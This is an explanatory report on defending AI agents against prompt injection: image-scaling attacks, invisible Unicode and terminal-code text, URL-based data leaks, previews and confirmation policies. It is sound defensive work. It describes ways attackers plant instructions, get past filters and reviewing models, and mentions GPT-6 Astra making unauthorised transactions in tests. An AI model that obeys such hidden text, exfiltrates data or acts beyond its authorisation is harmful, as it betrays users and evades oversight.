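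Researchers designed a filter that cleans an image before an ordinary scaling method runs. The filter uses the known scaling method and target size to identify which original pixels will affect the scaled copy. It replaces each of these with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any that the scaling method will also use. To change a median, an attacker would usually have to alter about half of the pixels in the surrounding window, which would visibly damage the full-size picture. A faster version of the filter uses a randomly chosen surrounding pixel instead of the median.

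The median filter and the random filter both blocked all the standard attacks. With the median filter, a classifier recovered the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked images and kept the same label for about 99% of untouched ones. With the random filter, these figures ranged from roughly 88% to 98%, depending on the scaling method. The researchers then adapted their attacks to the filters, but rewriting even 20% of the pixels in each window left clear traces. The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but in their tests the filter still ran almost ten times faster than the classifier.

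In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) examined the two filters and three methods for detecting manipulated images. All five stop an attacker from replacing one picture with another, but four still let an attacker use the scaling step to hide the slighter changes of an adversarial example. The median filter makes it hard to turn a white pixel black, because the median has to move a long way, but far fewer surrounding pixels have to change if the attacker needs only a slightly darker grey.

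In one of their tests, an attacker could query the classifier 20,000 times and make only small changes to each image. Attacks on the classifier alone succeeded for 53% of images. Attacks that also exploited scaling succeeded for 90% when scaling was undefended and 67% when it was protected by the median filter. Only the random filter removed the advantage of exploiting scaling, because on average it gives the surrounding pixels equal influence. However, it loses more accuracy on untouched images than the median filter does.

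Gao and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would follow hidden text. Their more general point also applies to agents. A defence can block a known attack but leave the underlying weakness open to other attacks, whereas refusing to resample removes the weakness. Their results also support limiting image size. In a test on photographs of faces with no defence, attacks succeeded for 86.2% of images at a scaling ratio of 3 and for all of them at a ratio of 5, compared with 18.3% when there was no scaling to exploit.

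Trail of Bits doubts that anyone can reliably pick a safe scaling method. Methods with the same name behave differently across libraries, which vary in how they smooth an image and align its pixels, and some libraries have had bugs. For example, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling when the scaling ratio is an odd whole number, whatever method the developer selected. An attacker can choose the image's size to produce such a ratio.

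The same study also examines detection, which, unlike cleaning an image, can reveal that someone is attempting an attack. When the attack changed the whole small copy, the detectors caught 99% to 100% of cases. When it changed only a small area, a detector that searches for repeating patterns caught 90%, and detectors that compare pixels directly caught at least 75%. An attacker who knew about the pattern detector could evade it, but direct comparison remained effective, so the researchers recommend using both. The lower figures are probably more relevant for agents, because a short line of hidden text may be closer to a change in a small area than to a completely different picture.

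### Text that survives careful scaling

Area averaging and the cleaning filters both assume that the attack depends on a small set of influential pixels. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures in which the text is instead part of the broad light and dark areas of a scene. Averaging preserves those areas, and a model can read the text more easily when the picture is small, much as a mosaic can become clearer from across a room.

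The researchers tested 300 images on four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to describe each image and any text in it, once at 512 by 512 pixels and once after shrinking. An attack counted as successful if the model missed the hidden text in the larger version but found it in the smaller one.

| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio | Average success |
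|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8.0 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4.0 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The effect is strong only when the shrinking is severe. No setting in the earlier table of Claude and GPT-6 Astra models would shrink a 512 by 512 image, and Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel version as a stress test rather than a model of real products. An attacker could get a similar ratio by starting from a much larger picture, but the copies in that table would then be 512 or 1,092 pixels wide rather than 64, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would be as strong at those sizes. It also measures only what models report. A person looking at the larger picture might notice text that the model missed.

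Agents also noticed hidden instructions far more often than they acted on them. The researchers placed the images on web pages and let agents based on two of the models use the pages. The agent noticed the hidden instruction more often, rising from 37.33% to 67.67% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and from 12.67% to 30.33% with GPT-4o. Relevant harmful actions rose only from 7 to 12 of 300 cases (2.33% to 4.00%) with Gemini and from 5 to 11 (1.67% to 3.67%) with GPT-4o. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them. Both models are also well behind current ones.

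General-purpose filters made no measurable difference. In a separate test on 100 images, with a smaller Qwen model and a looser standard for counting the text as read, attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence. Area averaging, a median filter, JPEG compression followed by area averaging, blurring and random masking all left the rate between 67% and 69%. The median filter was simpler than the filter Quiring and colleagues designed, but theirs also rebuilds pixels from the surrounding ones, which carry the text in these pictures. This is the best evidence so far for Trail of Bits' view that choosing a better scaling method isn't enough.

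Zhao and colleagues propose a detector called ScaleGuard. It compares the text a model can read in the 512-pixel image with the text it can read in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. If text that was absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the image. The researchers set its thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, then tested it on others:

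| Test | Images | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of ScaleGuard | 70 attack, 70 clean | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 |
| Attacker adapts once | 40 attack, 40 clean | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 |

The improvement is real, but many attacks still succeed and the samples are small. With 40 images, the 95% interval for the 15.0% figure runs from 5.0% to 27.5%. There were no false alarms among 70 clean images, but the true rate could still be about 4%, which would be a nuisance in a busy application. The results also depend on who judges them. Under a stricter standard that required an exact match with the hidden text, the first attack succeeded 15.7% of the time without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. For the adapted attack, the rates were 17.5% and 7.5%, but the sample is too small to establish a difference of that size.

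A determined attacker would also adapt more than once. ScaleGuard has to read each image ten times, and there are no published figures for the delay this adds. Partial protection may justify the extra work for a service that must accept large images from strangers. A service that can enforce a size limit gets a stronger guarantee against text revealed by shrinking, and only has to read the file's width and height.

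## Showing the user what the model sees and what it will do

A service that has to shrink large images can still show its users the result. An input preview shows exactly what the model will receive after every conversion. Before the harness carries out a tool call, an action preview shows exactly what the call will do. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, an input preview would have shown the user black text on a red background, and an action preview would have shown an email full of calendar entries addressed to a stranger.

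### What counts as a preview

Agents already display a good deal about their work, much of which is easy to mistake for a preview. A log, for example, records actions after they happen, so people can use it to find and repair damage but not to stop an email from being sent.

A summary written by the model can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people order a pizza through Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent wrote that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

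An explanation describes what a command is for, or why the agent chose it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user of Anthropic's coding agent can press a key at some permission prompts to get an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. This helps someone who doesn't know the command, but they may learn that it deletes every file matching a pattern without learning which files currently match.

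A preview therefore has to come from ordinary software that reads the real data. For the pizza order, it has to show what is in the shop's cart rather than the model's description of it.

### Faithful input previews

An input preview is faithful if it shows the same data that the model receives. The software has to create the preview after the last conversion, because an earlier preview would miss any changes from later resizing. It also has to display the preview before the model runs, because an agent can act on an image within seconds of reading it.

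A thumbnail of the uploaded file fails this test. The user's browser or phone usually makes the thumbnail, using its own size and scaling method, so the hidden text can be missing from the thumbnail but legible in the model's copy. Vertex AI Studio also failed, because it displayed the full-size original.

The easiest way to show the user what the model sees is to convert the image once, save the result, and send that file to both the model and the screen. The screen shouldn't shrink it again, since a copy 1,092 pixels wide displayed in a 100-pixel box is another thumbnail. An application that leaves resizing to the model provider never has the resized file to show.

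Many terminals can't display pictures, but a command-line tool can follow Trail of Bits' advice by saving the converted image, opening it in the computer's image viewer and waiting for the user to continue. An API has no screen, so it would have to return the converted image to the developer's program, which could display it.

### Text that only the model receives

Text can produce the same mismatch. A model receives the codes that stand for characters, and some of those codes draw nothing on a screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that duplicate ordinary letters and punctuation but that almost no font displays. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read these characters as ordinary text and follow instructions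 written in them.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, examined how this affects someone approving a new tool. An MCP server provides a text description of each tool. The user sees some version of it in an approval dialog, and the model receives the full text. Rashidi built a malicious server that used eight techniques to plant instructions in this text. All eight reached the model's context, and four got past a filter that searched for suspicious phrases. Only the technique using tag characters both got past the filter and was invisible to the user. The results were the same with three independently developed server libraries. The test measured what reached the model, not how often models would obey it. Rashidi concludes that an approval view has to match the model's input byte for byte.

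Text can also be hidden in a terminal, using control codes that change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes a test on an early version of Claude Code, in which a tool's output included a false address for downloading Windows software, on a line of white text against a white background. The user saw a gap, and the agent later recommended the address. Modern terminals recognise these codes by a single opening byte, so a program can replace that byte with a visible placeholder before it prints anything. The terminal then displays the hidden text normally.

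A web page can hide text without special characters by putting it in the background colour, beyond the edge of the window, or in an element that the browser never draws. An agent that works from screenshots receives little or none of this text, but an agent that reads the page's underlying code may receive all of it. A faithful preview for an agent that reads the code has to show the extracted text, because the user can't see the hidden parts in the browser.

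Software can replace each hidden character with a visible marker, or it can remove the characters. If it removes them, it has to do so before it makes separate copies of the text for the user and the model. If it cleans only the user's copy, the model still receives any instruction written in hidden characters, and the user can't see it.

Removing everything invisible would damage legitimate text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found 130 with no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file, though it warns that this depends on the context. Some of these characters join letters correctly in Persian or combine several emoji into one. Web pages also hide menus until someone opens them. A reasonable compromise is to remove the characters that ordinary text almost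 never needs and mark the others.

### Previewing an action

The natural preview of an email is the finished draft. It should show full email addresses, because anyone can use a display name such as "Accounts". *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) suggests showing the draft in a pane like a mail program's compose window. For a change to a file, it suggests a "diff", which shows the lines that an edit removes and adds.

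Even a complete draft can omit something the user needs to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so to catch the problem, the user has to see what is in the attachment or where its contents came from.

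The most useful part of a database preview is often the number of records the change would affect. Many databases can make a change provisionally, count the affected records and then cancel it. If a request to correct one customer's address would change 40,000 records, the agent has probably left out a condition.

Some programs also offer a dry run, which prints what they would do without doing it. The harness must then make sure that the action it carries out is the one the user saw.

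Building a preview must not itself cause harm. When someone posts a link, chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch it to show its title and a picture. Willison (2024) describes how an attacker could exploit this by getting a chatbot to post a link to the attacker's server with private data in the address. The data reaches the server as soon as the chat service fetches the link, before anybody clicks it.

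### Links that carry data

OpenAI built its Safe Url check for leaks of this kind. A web address can contain information as well as a destination. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a car search link that helps the user find a car but also reveals to the service that the user lives in London. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent open an address that contains something more private, then read that information in the server's records.

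A list of trusted websites wouldn't be enough, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings.

Safe Url checks the exact address instead. OpenAI keeps an index of addresses found on the public web by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If an address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because an address that already existed is unlikely to contain this user's data. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to find another way or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. OpenAI says the warning shows the user what information would be sent, which makes it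 an action preview. The check also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in its Deep Research tool.

The check protects only against leaks through the address itself, so a page in the public index can still contain hostile instructions. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and users then have to confirm every link to those sites, including harmless ones. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or may fail to apply it to new features. The warning also relies on the user recognising private information inside a long address, which is easy if the information is the word "London" and much harder if it is a string of scrambled characters.

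### A worked example: deleting old files

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent outputs a command to delete all files in one folder that haven't been changed for two years. A vague confirmation prompt would be "The agent wants to delete old files. Allow?" Most people would agree, since they asked for this.

The Claude Code handbook recommends asking which exact files a command touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard and whether anyone can reverse it. A good preview answers those questions before the user has to ask:

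| Detail | What the preview shows |
|---|---|
| Number | 1,284 files, 38 GB |
| Location | `/Shared/Finance`, including three subfolders |
| Sample | 12 files that someone opened in the past month, including `audit-template.xlsx` |
| Recoverability | No recycle bin; the nightly backup keeps deleted files for 30 days |

The harness can gather all of this without changing anything. It lists the files that match the pattern, counts them, reads their dates and checks what happens to deleted files on that drive.

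A preview of ten random files would include at least one of the 12 recently opened files only about 9% of the time, so the software should look for files that don't fit the description "old", such as those that people still open or that current documents link to. A user who sees the audit template in the list can tell the agent to leave those 12 files alone, or to move everything to an archive folder instead.

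### Hard cases

A 200-page document with 500 words a page gives the model 100,000 words, which would take a person nearly seven hours to read. A complete input preview is therefore possible but almost useless. Software can shorten the preview by showing only text that the model receives but a reader wouldn't see, such as invisible characters or text in the background colour. However, this won't find a hostile sentence in the visible text. The action preview is more useful here because its length doesn't depend on the document's. An email to an unknown address, for example, takes up only a few lines.

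An agent that browses overnight may take hundreds of screenshots, and waiting for someone to inspect each one would make it pointless to run the agent unattended. The application can instead save the exact images as a log, compare image scales automatically, and hold consequential actions until the user returns. Most participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, but they found its long record tiring to review afterwards. A short queue of action previews would be less work for them.

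**Faint text.** As with small print, users may miss pale grey words that the model can read, even when the preview is faithful. An application can increase the contrast, or run a text-recognition program and print the words it finds beside the image. But the program may also miss words that the model can read, so an empty result doesn't prove that the image contains no faint text.

A short command can start a long script, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do just by examining it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command in a sandbox before a separate automated approver decides whether to allow it. Caper saves the sandbox's state, runs the command and reports the observed effects to the approver. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them and gives the agent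 a reason.

On an existing benchmark, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. On the researchers' own benchmark, which hides the harmful behaviour inside tools that the command calls, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The large gap on the second benchmark makes sense, because a system that reads only the command is unlikely to detect harmful behaviour hidden in the tools.

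Undoing changes works for files inside the sandbox, but not for messages already sent or data already on someone else's server. Cutting off the network during the trial keeps the command from sending anything, but the command may then behave differently than it would with a connection. In such cases, an accurate preview must show the effect as unknown. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, reporting missing evidence as "unknown" rather than as safe.

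### Do previews help people catch mistakes?

The most direct evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Each person used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
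|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Those who saw more information approved fewer, and most of the improvement came from adding facts rather than from arranging them better. After statistical adjustment, the better arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The other differences between displays in the table are also uncertain, because each display was tested with 20 people.

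Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. It made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with both the full log and the stated effect. It also took twice as long as the short description, and at 33 seconds each, a hundred approvals would take 55 minutes. Because half of the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an office worker who sees a bad request once a month.

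The statements in this experiment were always correct. In the researchers' tests, the monitor that would have to produce them caught 107 of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 of 80 with complete records of the agent's activity and 51 of 80 with partial records. A user who relied on the statement would get no warning of the violations the monitor missed.

People want previews. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message. All 20 students objected that it hadn't asked first, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. When asked later which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews. But the study didn't test whether a preview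 would have helped them find an error.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who hadn't switched on action previews didn't notice that the agent had put four croissants in the shopping cart. But previews may not help much if people have to open them. *Foresee* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people doing practical tasks without an agent rarely opened optional previews unless someone prompted them. An agent should therefore show the preview of a consequential action automatically.

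A clearer display of an agent's finished work can make people more confident in wrong results. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a redesigned record of an agent's work, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the old one. But accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct answers out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one.

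*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people working with a coding agent, who readily noticed errors that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. This suggests that a preview should mark anything unusual, such as a recipient the user has never written to, so that people don't have to find it in a list of correct details.

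None of these studies tested previews of downscaled images. Trail of Bits reports no user test of its recommendation, and the 36 people in the study by Quiring and colleagues looked for manipulation in full-size pictures, not the small copies. Large black letters on a red background would be hard to miss in a preview, but someone glancing at it only to check that the right photograph has uploaded could easily overlook one pale line of text near the bottom.

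## Which actions count as sensitive

Previews and confirmations are worth the interruption only for sensitive actions, meaning those whose harm would be serious, hard to undo or felt outside the agent's workspace. An agent that previewed every tool call would stop before reading each calendar entry. Developers have to turn the definition of a sensitive action into rules that software can apply to each call.

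### Six criteria

A tool call can be sensitive for any of six reasons, and one is often enough:

- Reversibility: can anyone restore the earlier state, and at what cost?
- Money or legal effect: does the call pay, buy, sell or commit the user to a contract?
- Disclosure: does information reach someone who couldn't see it before?
- Access rights: does the call change who can read, alter or control something?
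- Code execution: does the call run a program, whose effects may be much wider than the call suggests?
- Scale: how many people or records does the call affect?

Whether a tool call can be reversed depends on what other people do after it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails outside parties. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. A supplier may already have shipped the goods by the time an agent cancels a purchase order.

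Access rights are easy to misjudge for the same reason. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

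Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the automated group because it considers them fully reversible. But if an impostor gets a password reset, changing the password back doesn't make the information they have read private again. The person who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, so this step doesn't stop an impostor who made the request. A reviewer audits a selection of the automated requests every two weeks, long after an intruder would have finished.

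Deleting logs can also do more harm than it appears to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, describes an agent with broad permission to install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. The company loses evidence it would need to investigate an attack, even though no customer data is lost. The guidance recommends holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it.

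For tools that execute code, the tool's name is almost no help in deciding whether a call is sensitive. The same `run_command` tool can list the files in a folder or erase them, so the harness has to check the command itself. If it can't determine what a command will do, it should treat the call as sensitive unless a sandbox contains the effects.

A rule based on scale has to count actions across tool calls. Deleting 40 meetings one at a time does the same damage as deleting them together, and ten payments of £90 would all get past a rule that requires confirmation only for payments over £100. The harness needs to keep a running total for the whole job or for the day.

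### Why "read" and "write" are too crude

An agent that can only read a database can't damage its records, but reading can still disclose private data. Opening a web page is nominally a read, yet the address can carry that data to the page's server, which is the leak that OpenAI's Safe Url check addresses. A simpler policy of asking only before a tool writes therefore has some merit, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of leak.

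Reading can also be risky because of what the agent reads. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the risk of tool calls made through the company's public API on a scale from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while calls that sent reminders to meeting participants, which write to other people's inboxes, averaged 1.7. A rule that treats every write as riskier than every read would rank these two actions in the wrong order. Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions, but not precise measurements.

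Steps that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. In a post on tool labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project cites what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to find private data and send it out. The post describes a demonstration that combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar connection and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. The risk of a tool that searches email therefore depends on which other tools the agent has.

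One response is to mark a session as "tainted" once the agent has read untrusted text, and to require approval for any later call that could send data out. An office assistant would then need approval for nearly every such call, because almost every job involves an email or invitation that somebody else wrote. A more workable rule would require approval only if the session has read both untrusted text and private data, and the next call would reach someone outside the organisation. The harness would have to track all three facts, but it wouldn't need to decide whether any of the text was hostile.

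### Eight tool calls for one assistant

The table applies the criteria to the assistant that moved the budget meeting. The harness runs "automatic" calls without confirmation and "confirmed" calls only after the user approves them. The assistant can't make "forbidden" calls even with the user's approval.

| Tool call | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the entry for tomorrow's budget meeting | Automatic | It changes nothing and sends nothing out, though the description may contain a stranger's text |
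| Save a draft reply | Automatic | Nobody receives it, and the user can delete it |
| Mail the four attendees, all colleagues, about the new time | Automatic | Nobody can unsend it, but the user asked for it and a second message can correct a mistake |
| Mail an address the user has never written to | Confirmed | It may permanently disclose information to an outsider |
| Add an outside guest to a meeting | Confirmed | The calendar service may send the guest the description and the list of attendees |
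| Open a web address from an invitation | Confirmed | The address may carry private data to its server |
| Delete a weekly series with 30 attendees | Confirmed | It affects many people and may remove notes from past meetings |
| Forward all incoming mail to an outside address | Forbidden | It gives an outsider continuing access to future mail, including password resets |

The row on emailing colleagues is the most debatable. OpenAI says it often designs its agents to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase, and a cautious developer could do the same. Automatic sending is defensible only while the message is narrow. If the message would include an attachment or text from another document, the harness should ask for confirmation even when every recipient is a colleague.

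The harness can skip some confirmations. If it finds the new address in the request the user typed, it can send the mail without asking, since text in an invitation can't alter what the user typed. A web address that appears in a public index is also less likely to contain the user's data.

The assistant may not set up the forwarding rule because one careless approval would have a lasting effect. Users who want to forward their mail can change the setting themselves in a minute, so the ban causes them little inconvenience. The same reasoning wouldn't justify banning mail to new addresses, because sending such mail is part of an assistant's ordinary work.

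### How many actions are irreversible

Asking users to confirm irreversible actions would cause few interruptions if such actions are rare. Anthropic's study found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 calls from the public API, using the context of each call, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

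The figure is much less informative about office assistants. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and the study counted calls rather than jobs, so an agent that edited a file 200 times counted 200 times as much as one that sent a single email. The assistant in the budget-meeting example made only two calls, and one of them sent a message that nobody could take back.

Claude's classifications may also be wrong. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints prevented its staff from inspecting customer data. The staff often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Because the study examined each call in isolation, it couldn't detect a series of reversible steps that together did permanent harm. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, so the share may have changed as agents took on other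 work.

### Who decides

#### The tool's author

MCP lets the author of a tool attach four labels that describe its behaviour:

| Label | What it tells the harness | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | Assume that it makes changes |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, rather than only add to it | Assume that they can |
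| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | Assume that it isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | Assume that it does |

The defaults are cautious, but nothing in the protocol checks a tool's label against its code, so a hostile server can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore says to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, according to the project's post, most clients treat a server as trustworthy because the user installed it.

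A harness can still safely use an untrusted label if it uses the label only to add confirmations. An attacker gains nothing by labelling a tool as destructive, but falsely labelling it as harmless could remove the user's only chance to stop it if labels could cancel confirmations.

The specification also requires the user to consent explicitly before any tool runs. Taken literally, this would rule out automatic calls, but the project's post suggests skipping the dialog for read-only tools from trusted servers, so consent given in advance seems to be enough.

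Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. They don't show whether a particular email goes to a colleague or a stranger, or what the tool could do in combination with others. Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI staff on trust and sensitivity. Richer labels would help a harness detect risky combinations, but the post advises developers to rely on fixed controls for guarantees.

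#### A fixed policy

A fixed policy can check the arguments of a call as well as the tool's name. It can let `send_mail` run for addresses inside the company and hold it for all others, or require confirmation for payments above a certain amount. The same call always gets the same result, and hostile text can't create an exception.

Its weakness is that somebody has to anticipate the cases. A rule that allows all company addresses will also allow a mailing list that includes outside contractors, and a rule written for the mail tool won't cover the calendar tool that sends invitations. The joint guidance warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can let agents reach resources and commands they weren't meant to have. Unfamiliar tools and arguments should wait for approval by default, even though this means more approval requests whenever a developer adds a tool.

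#### The model itself

A model can notice problems that the rules don't cover. If the user says "tell the team" and belongs to two teams, a tool call may satisfy every rule and still send the message to the wrong team. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action, and 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

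These figures cover only the questions Claude Code asked. Measuring whether it asked when it should have requires a set of tasks in which people have decided in advance where the model should stop. Recall is the share of those points at which the model stops, and precision is the share of its questions that were necessary. Both measures are needed because a model could achieve perfect recall by asking before every action.

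Precision is hard to achieve because sensitive actions are rare. If eight of 1,000 tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a model that asks before 90% of the irreversible calls and only 2% of the others would ask about 27 questions, of which only seven would be necessary. It would still make roughly one irreversible call without asking.

GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests, which is a reason not to leave purchases to the model's judgement alone. These transactions don't measure recall, though, because a model can avoid an unauthorised purchase either by asking first or by declining to buy.

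Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because the text that misdirects the model can also lead it to skip asking the user for confirmation. OpenAI designed its agent to check before sensitive actions, but warns that a broad instruction, such as to review the user's emails and take whatever action is needed, makes it easier for hostile content to mislead the model.

#### A second model

A separate model can judge each tool call before it runs. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses one to allow or block actions that its allowlists and sandbox don't already cover, so the model reviews only a small share of the agent's actions. The reviewing model can consider context that a fixed rule would miss, and it has no task of its own to finish.

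It can also be inconsistent. Cursor ran the same cases repeatedly to find any that the model sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, such as a case allowed six times and blocked four. The company usually concluded that its instructions to the model were too vague. If the decisions in that example were independent, an agent that tried the action three times would get through at least once 94% of the time. A harness should therefore remember a refusal and apply it to later attempts, rather than ask the second model again.

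A second model that reads the same hostile web page as the first may be misled by the same text. Showing it only the user's request and the proposed call reduces this risk, but may leave it without enough information to judge the call.

The fixed policy should settle the clear cases first. Either model should then be able to add a question or a block, but not remove a confirmation that the policy requires. The joint guidance supports the main part of this arrangement, saying that the system's designers or operators should decide when a person has to approve an action and shouldn't delegate that decision to the agent. IMDA likewise recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

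### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance agrees that people should approve the most consequential actions, but the examples differ.

| Guidance | Actions that need a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Joint guidance from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (May 2026) | High-impact actions, with system resets, network egress and deleting critical records as examples |
| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 (May 2026, updated in June) | High-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount |
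| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Controls in proportion to risk, with guidance on authorising, recording and escalating agents' actions |
| Frontier Model Forum brief (June 2026) | High-stakes or irreversible actions |

The joint guidance, co-written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the most detailed. It recommends that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many agents already on sale go beyond that advice, because they buy goods and send mail.

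The account of the Monetary Authority, Singapore's financial regulator, comes from Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Pan suggests that a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent, which gives banks a strong reason to require approval only where it matters.

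The joint guidance, Singapore's general framework and the Forum's brief are not legally binding. The NSA, which co-wrote the joint guidance, says organisations "are encouraged" to review it and adopt its measures. Singapore's framework offers best practices, and the Forum is an industry body that cannot make rules for others. Pan writes that the Monetary Authority's guidelines "urge" institutions to apply proportionate controls. This sounds like advice too, although a bank has more reason to follow its regulator's guidelines than an industry brief. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

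None of the four requires approval of every action, and Anthropic argues that no rule should, because such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but even a reasonable-sounding category can be too broad, as with the joint guidance's example of "network egress". The term means sending data out of a network, which an agent does whenever it requests an outside web page, so an operator who took the example literally would have to approve every page the agent opened. Requiring approval only for unfamiliar destinations, or for requests that might contain private data, would address the same risk with far fewer interruptions.

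## How a confirmation works

A confirmation protects people only if ordinary software holds the tool call while a person decides and, if they approve, runs the same call they saw.

### From proposal to execution

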